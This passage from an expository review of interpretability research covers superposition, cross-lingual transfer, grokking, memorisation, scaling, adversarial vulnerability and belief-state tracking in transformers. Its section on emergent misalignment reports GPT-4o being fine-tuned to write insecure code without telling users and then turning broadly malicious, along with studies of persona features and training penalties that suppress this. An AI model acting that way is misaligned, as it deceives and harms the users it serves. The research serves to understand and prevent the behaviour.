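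Generalisation also fails when two attributes never vary separately in training. Suppose the correct output is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, and every French text in the training data is formal while no other text is. If the two attributes have perpendicular directions of equal length, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. A readout whose weights start at zero therefore ends up with 0.5 for "French" and 0.5 for "formal". This fits the training data perfectly, but it gives 0.5 to both an informal French text, which should get 1, and a formal English text, which should get 0.

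### Grammar and facts in several languages

Translations are a natural test of shared representations because they have the same meaning but often no words in common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for antonyms that were active in all three languages, and others specific to each language. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, the model gave a synonym instead, still in the language of the prompt.

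For grammar, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested fifteen languages and four models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", and searched for a single direction $v$ of length 1 that controls the verb. The intervention takes the activation $h$ from one prompt and replaces only its coordinate along $v$ with that of the other prompt's activation $h_s$:

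$$h' = h + (h_s \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Boguraev and colleagues used pairs of English examples to find the direction that best turns "is" into "are", then applied it unchanged to Italian or Bulgarian sentences. They did the same for pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and for questions with a missing object ("I know what she saw").

In all four models, directions from one language shifted predictions in other languages significantly more than in two control tests, one with unrelated words as the answers and one with a different grammatical construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, and this similarity explained the pattern better than language family did. Matching words with their translations is unlikely to explain all of the transfer, because the directions for agreement and missing objects also worked when new words replaced the original answers.

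These interventions show that a model uses the same direction for several languages. They don't show that it learned Italian grammar partly from English text, because training on each language separately could in principle produce the same direction. Testing whether it learned across languages requires changing the training data.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied how facts transfer between languages. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian with some English mixed in. In one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 people, places and other subjects. They then tested the model on 500 facts about those subjects, such as where Einstein died, by having it choose between the right answer and four plausible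 wrong ones.

| Persian training data | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian, if correct in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Everything | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% |
| All mentions of the subjects removed | 32.4% | 39.9% |

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. When trained without any Persian text that mentioned the subjects, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong. In the model with no Persian training, the gap was only 3.4 points. But the model still failed in Persian on most of the facts it got right in English. The loss of data can't explain this drop in Persian accuracy, because removing a similar amount of random text did no harm. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English hardly transferred. Even for subjects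 with one to ten million mentions, accuracy was 51%, compared with 82% when the model was also trained on Persian text about them.

The test is hard because the model has to connect a Persian-script name it has never seen with an English name that shares no tokens with it. Oji and colleagues tried to make this easier by reintroducing the names in neutral Persian sentences that contained no relevant facts, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suggest that the model may have built a shallow, Persian-only representation of each name, although the repetitive sentences could also have caused the drop.

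This pattern is expected if a person's two names have nearly perpendicular vectors. Oji and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so the vectors could also overlap, but in layers too late for the model to use the overlap when recalling facts, or along directions it doesn't use to recall them. Either way, a model can share its grammar across languages and still keep much of its factual knowledge separate.

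### From memorised sums to circles

Researchers can watch small networks replace separately stored answers with a shared representation. The standard task is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by, say, 113, so that $100 + 20 = 7$. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible pairs of inputs. Usually, a small transformer trains on 30% of them and soon gets those right while failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

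Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It places the numbers around several circles, going round circle $k$ at a different speed, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Up to a weight for each circle, the score of answer $c$ is

$$s_c = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}$$

The wrap-around needs no extra step, because moving 113 places brings a number back to where it started. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a transformer can add two numbers this way using the trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, which only require multiplying the numbers' coordinates.

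A single circle isn't enough in practice, because with $k = 1$ the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. Adding a circle with $k = 40$ changes these scores to 2 and 0.39, but an answer off by three still scores 1.91, and lowering that score requires further circles.

Each number takes part in 225 of the 12,769 sums, so a training step that improves the position of 100 on a circle helps with all 225 sums that include 100, even those left out of training. Memorising the answer to one sum would not help with the others. Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies from the trained network. Deleting the few it used reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it, so the shared code causes this network's correct answers on new sums.

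It is less clear why the code appears so late. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) changed the architecture to make a circular code easier to learn. The change forces every vector in the residual stream and the output matrix to have the same length, so only angles can carry information. Accuracy on training and unseen examples then rose together from the start on modular addition and multiplication, with no separate memorisation phase.

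As a control, Yildirim applied the same constraint to a task where order matters, combining two rearrangements of five objects. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training examples but did not generalise with any random seed in the time allowed. This makes it unlikely that the constraint helps simply by stabilising training. The experiment is still weaker evidence about the circles than Nanda and colleagues' deletions, because fixing the length of every vector changes much else about how a network learns.

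Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced this to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. They fall into separate clusters, one for each period of the number code.

The researchers then trained probes only on prompts like "6+8=" and used them to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "four months after March", for example, setting the internal sum to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June. This steering worked for months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to make the number signal ten times its normal size. The four tasks therefore depend on a common representation. Because the experiments used a model that was already trained, they don't show whether Llama learned calendar arithmetic faster because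 it could already add.

The sharing is also more limited than one might expect. When Llama got a month wrong, Feucht and colleagues patched its activation into a plain addition prompt, and the output was the correct sum in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", Llama had computed 30 but couldn't convert it into June. Llama usually converts 14 into February, but it can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it apparently can't use its month conversion for the same calculation in mathematical notation.

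Similarly shaped representations don't show that models use the same method. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in functional structure.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Generalisation is sometimes unwanted. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model must have learned something else from the original data, such as an intent to harm the user. In that data, insecure code and apparent malice always appeared together, like "French" and "formal" in the example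 above.

If overlap explains the effect, then training on insecure code should push the parameters in a direction that also makes other malicious answers more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested almost exactly this by comparing gradients. The gradients of broadly misaligned answers were more similar to those of insecure code than to those of closely matched secure code. The formula with $\nabla y_a \cdot \nabla y_b$ predicts this, but gradient similarity is still only correlational evidence.

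*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a single direction that makes a normal chat model misaligned when added to its activations, and restores a misaligned model's alignment when deleted. The direction from one fine-tuned model also worked on others trained on different harmful data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) examines the sparse-autoencoder features whose activation rose most in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. Several represented misaligned personas, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes them as causally linked to the misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning may therefore make models act like a kind of character they had already learned to represent from their training text.

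**Reuse of older functions.** Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already has:

- Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its original version, including in models with emergent misalignment, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.
- *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found only small changes in which neurons were active.
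- In Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.
- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their link to misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in every fine-tuned model.

These findings are consistent with the broad effect working through representations that existed before fine-tuning. But small changes can have large consequences, and most of these comparisons can't distinguish the changes that cause misalignment from those that accompany it.

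The most direct test is to stop the shared features from changing during training and see whether the broad effect still occurs. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, after which 40% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They compared this model with the original using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20, and looked for features that caused misalignment when strengthened in the original and reduced it when reversed in the fine-tuned model. They kept the 20 features with the most reliable effects.

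They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For the features that had risen, it is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \text{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the value of feature $k$. A matching term applies to features that had fallen. The penalty is zero unless a feature moves in the direction linked to misalignment, so the model remains free to change in other ways.

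Penalising the same 20 features, found with financial advice, also reduced misalignment when the training data was bad advice on health, law, careers, education or cars, or code with vulnerabilities. At one strength of the penalty, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, with performance on that task down by only about 4%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, worked less well or not at all.

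This is much better causal evidence than steering a finished model, because it shows that the narrow lesson normally spreads through these features and that the model can learn the lesson without them. But they weren't the only route. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for several epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under a strong penalty. Restoring the original layer-20 activations removed it again, so it still passed through that layer. A new search there found other features that could produce misalignment. Penalising those as well kept it lower, so the domains evidently share more than 20 dictionary entries.

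A model can learn a narrow task without becoming broadly malicious, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the general solution appears to be more stable and more efficient. The chimpanzee and gorilla example may show why. Changing one output without the other took weights 1.67 times as large, and the training data did not reward the larger change. Kozlowski and Boutyline's measurements make overlapping representations plausible here too, since the strongest pattern among their 32 scales in both humans and Llama models was good versus bad. They suggest that such geometry may affect how undesirable behaviour spreads, but they tested steering, not training.

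In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. With medical data, stopping training early avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

The simple linear account, in which $b$ changes in step with $a$ from the beginning, could still fit this timing, because a steady change in scores can look sudden in a model's answers. If a malicious answer's score starts 8 points below a normal one's, its probability is 0.03%. Closing half the gap raises that to only 1.8%, which a small test could miss, and closing the rest raises it to 50%. Tracking the scores during fine-tuning would show whether the broad change starts late or only becomes visible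 late.

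## What sharing dimensions costs

Overlap can do harm in ways other than unwanted transfer between tasks. A network can use its shared dimensions to memorise training examples. Interference between features also raises the network's loss, and an attacker can exploit that interference.

### Storing examples instead of features

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues saw fresh data at every training step, so they couldn't memorise any of it. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of $T$ examples. Each example had 10,000 possible features, each active with probability 0.001, and was scaled to length 1. The network had to compress each example into two numbers and rebuild it from them.

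With a small dataset, the network stored the training examples in superposition instead of the features. The examples' activation vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the feature directions had no regular arrangement.

This works because the examples have so little in common. Each contains about ten active features, and two examples share one only about 1% of the time, so they are almost perpendicular. Suppose they are exactly perpendicular and the network puts them at the corners of a polygon with radius $r$. An example's activation has a dot product of $r^2$ with its own corner and $r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$ with the nearest ones. Suitable negative constants remove the false readings and leave the correct one at full strength if

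$$r^2\big(1 - \cos(2\pi/T)\big) = 1$$

For five examples, $r$ is 1.2, as in the pentagon of features described earlier. It rises to 6.8 for 30 examples and 22.5 for 100. Two dimensions can therefore hold any number of such examples if the weights can keep growing and the arithmetic is precise enough. The stored examples help little with new data, which combines the features differently.

With about 5,000 examples or more, the networks placed five of the features on a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. With intermediate amounts of data, the structure was messy and the error on new examples peaked, so adding data raised the error before lowering it. Researchers call this pattern double descent. In some ranges, making the network wider also increased the error.

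Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, replicated the main findings. The height of the peak is much less certain than its existence. The error peaked at about 1.01 in the original experiment, barely above the error of 1 that a network would get by always outputting zeros. In Jermyn's version it rose as high as 5,000, and nobody found the reason for the difference. Strong weight decay removed the peak.

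Jermyn also looked for what triggers the switch from examples to features. It happened once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. This threshold held across very different levels of sparsity and didn't change with weight decay. The pattern was less clear in wider networks.

Memorised examples can also displace features. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, the network stored it in place of one of the five features. When he repeated more than five different examples, the network stored five of them and no features. This is the most direct evidence that sharing dimensions has a drawback, because storing a single example displaced a feature that applied to new data.

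Henighan and colleagues leave open whether real models memorise in this way. Chris Olah measured how much of a dimension each training image had to itself in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A few images had almost 100 times the typical share, and they tended to be strange outliers. This fits the idea that the network had memorised them but is far from conclusive.

### Memorised facts with a geometry

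Some facts have to be memorised because no pattern predicts them, such as which city is a country's capital. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, compare two ways to store links between items. Let $e_u$ be the vector of item $u$. The two ways of scoring a link between $u$ and $v$ are

$$e_u^\top M e_v \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_u \cdot e_v$$

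In the lookup on the left, the matrix $M$ stores all the links, and the item vectors are nearly perpendicular and contain no information about them. In the geometric memory on the right, the positions of the vectors encode the links, so storing one link also affects the scores of others.

To find out which kind transformers learn, they used a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. The model learned every link in both directions. For 75% of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the last node. On the remaining paths, its accuracy reached 100% in some graphs, with paths of up to ten links. A lookup would have to follow those links one after another, with no training on the steps in between. Models with frozen item vectors failed to learn the task.

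The model succeeded because the first and last nodes of each path had similar item vectors, which let it match them in one step. This similarity appeared even when the model trained only on single links.

A memory can contain relations that were never stated in training. Suppose, for example, that $a$ is linked to $b$, and $b$ to $c$. The strongest pattern in the table of links gives the three items weights of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5, with a strength of 1.41. A memory that keeps only this pattern scores each real link at $1.41 \times 0.5 \times 0.71 = 0.5$. It also gives $a$ and $c$ a score of $1.41 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, although no training example connects them. This score is useful for finding a route from $a$ to $c$, but misleading as evidence of a direct link.

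For the same reason, Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect geometric memory to make facts harder to edit, delete or retrieve exactly, but they did not test this. Their models were small or medium-sized and learned only symbolic graphs. Earlier studies of whether language models can combine two memorised facts without writing out the steps have had mixed results.

A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the geometry, because the geometry also appeared in a simplified two-layer model with 100 dimensions and far fewer nodes. On tiny graphs, wide models could learn the lookup in two training steps, whereas learning the geometry took about 100. It is still unknown why training ends up with the geometry, and making a model wider wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

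### Why loss falls with width

Interference may also explain why wider language models predict text better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They used weight decay to control how many features the networks stored.

If a network stores only the $m$ most common features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. When the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha > 1$, this total falls roughly as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$. The benefit of width therefore depends on how steeply feature frequencies fall in the data. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%.

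If the network stores every feature, the loss comes from interference instead. If only feature $j$ is active, with a value of 1, it adds $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ to the squared error on every other feature $i$. Dividing the earlier bound on the total squared overlap by the number of pairs gives

$$\text{average of } (w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d-m}{m(d-1)} \;\approx\; \frac1m \qquad\text{for } d \gg m$$

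If the directions come close to this bound, doubling the width halves the interference. The ReLU and the learned constants reduce the error, but Liu and colleagues argue, without solving the model exactly, that they don't change how the error scales with width. In their experiments, the fitted exponent was between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions, though it rose above 1 when a few features were far more common than the rest. At equal width, networks that shared dimensions had lower losses than those that dropped features.

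A language model has a different loss, so the argument needs another step. Suppose that token $y$ is the only correct continuation and that the final activation vector has length 1 and points exactly along $u_y$, the row for $y$ in the output matrix. Write $r$ for the length of $u_y$ and $x_w = u_w \cdot u_y / r$ for the score of a wrong token $w$. The loss is then

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{w \neq y} e^{x_w - r}\Big) \approx e^{-r}\sum_{w\neq y}\Big(1 + x_w + \frac{x_w^2}{2}\Big)$$

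as long as the scores $x_w$ and the whole sum are small. The constant term doesn't depend on $m$. Liu and colleagues assume that the same is true of the total of the $x_w$, which they attribute to tokens that can follow the same text, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like". That leaves the squared overlaps, which shrink as $1/m$ if $r$ stays the same.

They tested the prediction on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted

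$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

with the same $C$ and $a$ for every model, and a separate $L_0$ for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent $a$ came out at $0.91 \pm 0.04$, so doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a similar exponent, $0.88 \pm 0.06$. In those models, doubling the width went with about 5.7 times as many parameters.

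The exponents are close to the prediction, but several gaps remain between the derivation and the fit. Liu and colleagues treat each token as a feature and examine only the output matrix. As Shi and colleagues point out, this omits the intermediate layers, where features such as "is sarcastic" would matter. The squared overlaps in the output matrix fell roughly as $1/m$, but random directions would give the same result.

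Wider models usually have more layers too, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown, that the loss due to limited depth shrinks at a similar rate. A rival theory also predicts an exponent near 1, on the grounds that many parameters do the same job and their independent errors average out. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to models with more parameters than they need. Superposition is therefore a plausible cause of the improvement with width, but the fit doesn't establish that it is the cause.

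### Pushing many overlaps the same way

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network give the wrong answer. Superposition can make such changes more powerful. If an attacker changes each feature value $f_j$ by $\delta_j$, the reading of feature $i$ changes by $\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)\,\delta_j$. When the whole change has length $\varepsilon$, the best attack makes each $\delta_j$ proportional to $w_i \cdot w_j$, which shifts the reading by

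$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The square root is 1 if the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. For 10,000 features spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, it is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. About 90% of the shift then comes from other features, each of which typically changes by about 1% of $\varepsilon$. Ordinary inputs rarely have this effect because few features are active and their overlaps partly cancel. Adding a negative constant before a ReLU can block one small false reading, but thousands of small false readings with the same sign can add up to more than the constant blocks.

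In their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, got a similar result with stronger attacks, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to withstand adversarial attacks. This reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attack vectors were 80% as long as the input. They expect robust models to perform worse in general, because models with less superposition represent fewer features.

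**Attacks on a classifier.** Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input into $m$ numbers, $h = Ex$, and scores each class by the dot product of $h$ with that class's direction. To turn an answer from class $s$ into class $t$, the most effective change to the input is proportional to

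$$E^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

An attack can change the evidence for classes that seem unrelated to it. Let $w_s = (1, 0)$ and $w_t = (0, 1)$, and suppose the network writes evidence for each class along the same direction it reads. If a third class has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, its dot product with $w_t - w_s$ is zero, so the attack doesn't change the evidence for that class. If its direction is $(0.71, -0.71)$, the dot product is $-1.41$, and the attacker gains most by reducing the evidence for that class.

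Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When $m$ equalled the number of classes, the network gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change large enough to flip the network's answer also changed which class had the most evidence.

Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured how often the network was still right under attack:

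| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The total number of classes rises along each row as the overlap changes. This seems to have its own effect, since with one class per dimension, accuracy is lower with five classes than with two, even though neither network needs any overlap. A more specific test kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then didn't change the evidence for that class.

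The same account helps explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Attacks transferred only 5% of the time between networks that were trained on uncorrelated inputs and had arranged their classes differently. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their classes similarly.

**Image models.** Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across attacks on a ten-class dataset, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect in networks without a narrow layer, because it made them use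 fewer of their dimensions.

Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, so removing the forced overlap at the output doesn't make an image model safe. Shi and colleagues note that robustness stayed low and roughly constant as the layer's width changed. Overlap at the output therefore seems to affect which changes an attack makes more than whether it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

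Measurements in the hidden layers of image models conflict on whether more robust models have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, instead estimated the number of features and found that it can increase as models become more robust. Neither method counts overlapping features directly, and none of these experiments tested attacks on a language model.

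### Does superposition help generalisation?

Liu and colleagues' networks did better when they shared dimensions than when they dropped features. But the networks received new data at every step, so the comparison shows that storing more features helps when data is unlimited. With limited data, Henighan and colleagues' networks shared dimensions to store individual training examples, which didn't help with new ones.

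Useful transfer between gorillas and chimpanzees, or between languages, depends on related items having similar vectors. This can happen even when a model has dimensions to spare, as in Noroozizadeh and colleagues' graphs. Evidence that similarity helps a model generalise therefore does not show that representing more features than it has dimensions also helps.

Experiments suggest that superposition can help or hurt a network. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which a small network learned from another network's outputs. Its loss fell as a power of training time, and the exponent was up to ten times as large when a bottleneck forced superposition as when the network learned features one after another. Kong and colleagues found that splitting neurons into sparser ones, without adding nonzero weights, improved accuracy, especially where many features had shared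 a neuron. Random splits worked almost as well as planned ones.

Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation, learning from fewer examples, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Chen and colleagues report faster learning, but nobody has shown this in a language model.

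## Tracking the hidden state behind the text

A written record of a board game lists the moves but doesn't show the board. To predict the next move, a reader has to work out the position, because which moves are legal depends on it. Similarly, what a character in a story knows can determine what happens next even if no sentence mentions it.

### A process with three hidden states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a process that repeatedly writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The hidden state is Z, O or R, depending on whether the 0, the 1 or the random digit comes next. An observer who knows the rules but starts reading at an unknown point at first gives each state a probability of 1/3.

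Suppose the first digit is 0. State Z always produces a 0, O never does, and R does half the time. Multiplying by 1/3 gives 1/3, 0 and 1/6, which add up to 1/2. Dividing by that total gives a probability of 2/3 that the process was in Z and 1/3 that it was in R. It has since moved on by one step, so it is now in O with probability 2/3 and in Z with probability 1/3. This is Bayes' rule combined with the known transitions:

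$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,P(x, j \mid i)}{\sum_i b_i\,P(x \mid i)}$$

Here $b_i$ is the probability of state $i$ before the token $x$, and $P(x, j \mid i)$ is the probability that the process produces $x$ and moves from $i$ to $j$. We call the list of probabilities $b$ a belief state.

| Digits so far | Belief in Z, O, R | Next digit is 0 | Digit after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
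| 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The histories 01 and 10 give the same odds for the next digit but different belief states. If the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 following 01 and 1 following 10. A predictor that stored only the next-digit odds would lack the information it needs one step later.

A recurrent network has to carry this information forward in its state. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so in principle it could work out this information later. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether a transformer stores belief states.

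### Belief states in small transformers

A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with a 64-dimensional residual stream, on a three-state process whose belief states form a fractal in this triangle. They used linear regression to find a plane in the final layer where the activations reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

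In that process, similar beliefs also give similar next-token probabilities, so the fractal could reflect only the model's next-token predictions. A second process separates beliefs from predictions. It generates two random binary digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

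For this second process, the regression failed on each layer separately and worked only when it used all the layers together. Its failure on the final layer fits the earlier argument that contexts with the same next-token probabilities end up with the same final vector.

These results show that belief states can be read from the transformer's activations, but the researchers didn't intervene on those activations, so it remained unclear how the transformer updates the belief states and whether it uses them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers make these updates and found that attention heads perform a partial, parallel version of Bayesian updating.

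Real text depends on many hidden variables, which could make belief states very large. A belief about a process with three hidden states takes two numbers, since the three probabilities sum to one. Five such processes have $3^5 = 243$ combined states, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers. Tracking each process separately takes only ten, and loses no information if the processes are independent once the tokens are known.

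In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five processes of this size. Each token combined the outputs of all five, so the vocabulary didn't reveal the separate processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and each process had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. A model with 480 dimensions, enough to represent the full joint belief, gave similar results.

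The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately did lose information. The models still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training, and used more only later, when the noise was high. This suggests that training favours representing the processes separately, even when that loses some accuracy. It doesn't suggest superposition, which the toy models wouldn't predict here because all five processes are active at every token.

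### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that a sequence model can track a hidden state comes from Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The moves completely determine the board, so an ideal predictor could compute this hidden state exactly, but doing so takes many steps because a disc can change colour repeatedly.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player put a disc, and the model received no other information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. In another run, they removed all games starting with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data. The error rate on games with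 any of the four openings was still only 0.02%, so the model couldn't have been repeating memorised games.

A small nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method also worked for boards that can't occur in a legal game.

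Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found the simpler code described earlier, which labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Using this code, they could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector, with an average of 0.10 errors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learn the board layout.

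But the board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the model seems to use the board alongside quicker rules. One such rule might combine "this square is empty" with "my discs surround it". Later work by jylin04 and colleagues, cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes the Othello model's computations as a bag of heuristics instead of a coherent world model. Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in language models.

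### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts well has learned something it can apply to a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of planet positions. The model predicted positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

In Newtonian mechanics, the hidden state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The force on a planet follows directly from it:

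$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't depend on distance. A simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

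They also devised a general test for cases with a known list of states. It gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on 100 labelled examples, and repeats this with 100 sets of labels. If the model generalises by state, it should always give the same label to two histories that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to histories that lead to different states. The test scores these two behaviours separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for none.

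On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on millions of games therefore did not make the model generalise by board, at least on the 210 ten-move openings tested.

In its errors, the model tended to group histories by what could come next, even when their later continuations would differ. It scored 0.46 at telling two boards apart when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't, which is the same distinction as between 01 and 10.

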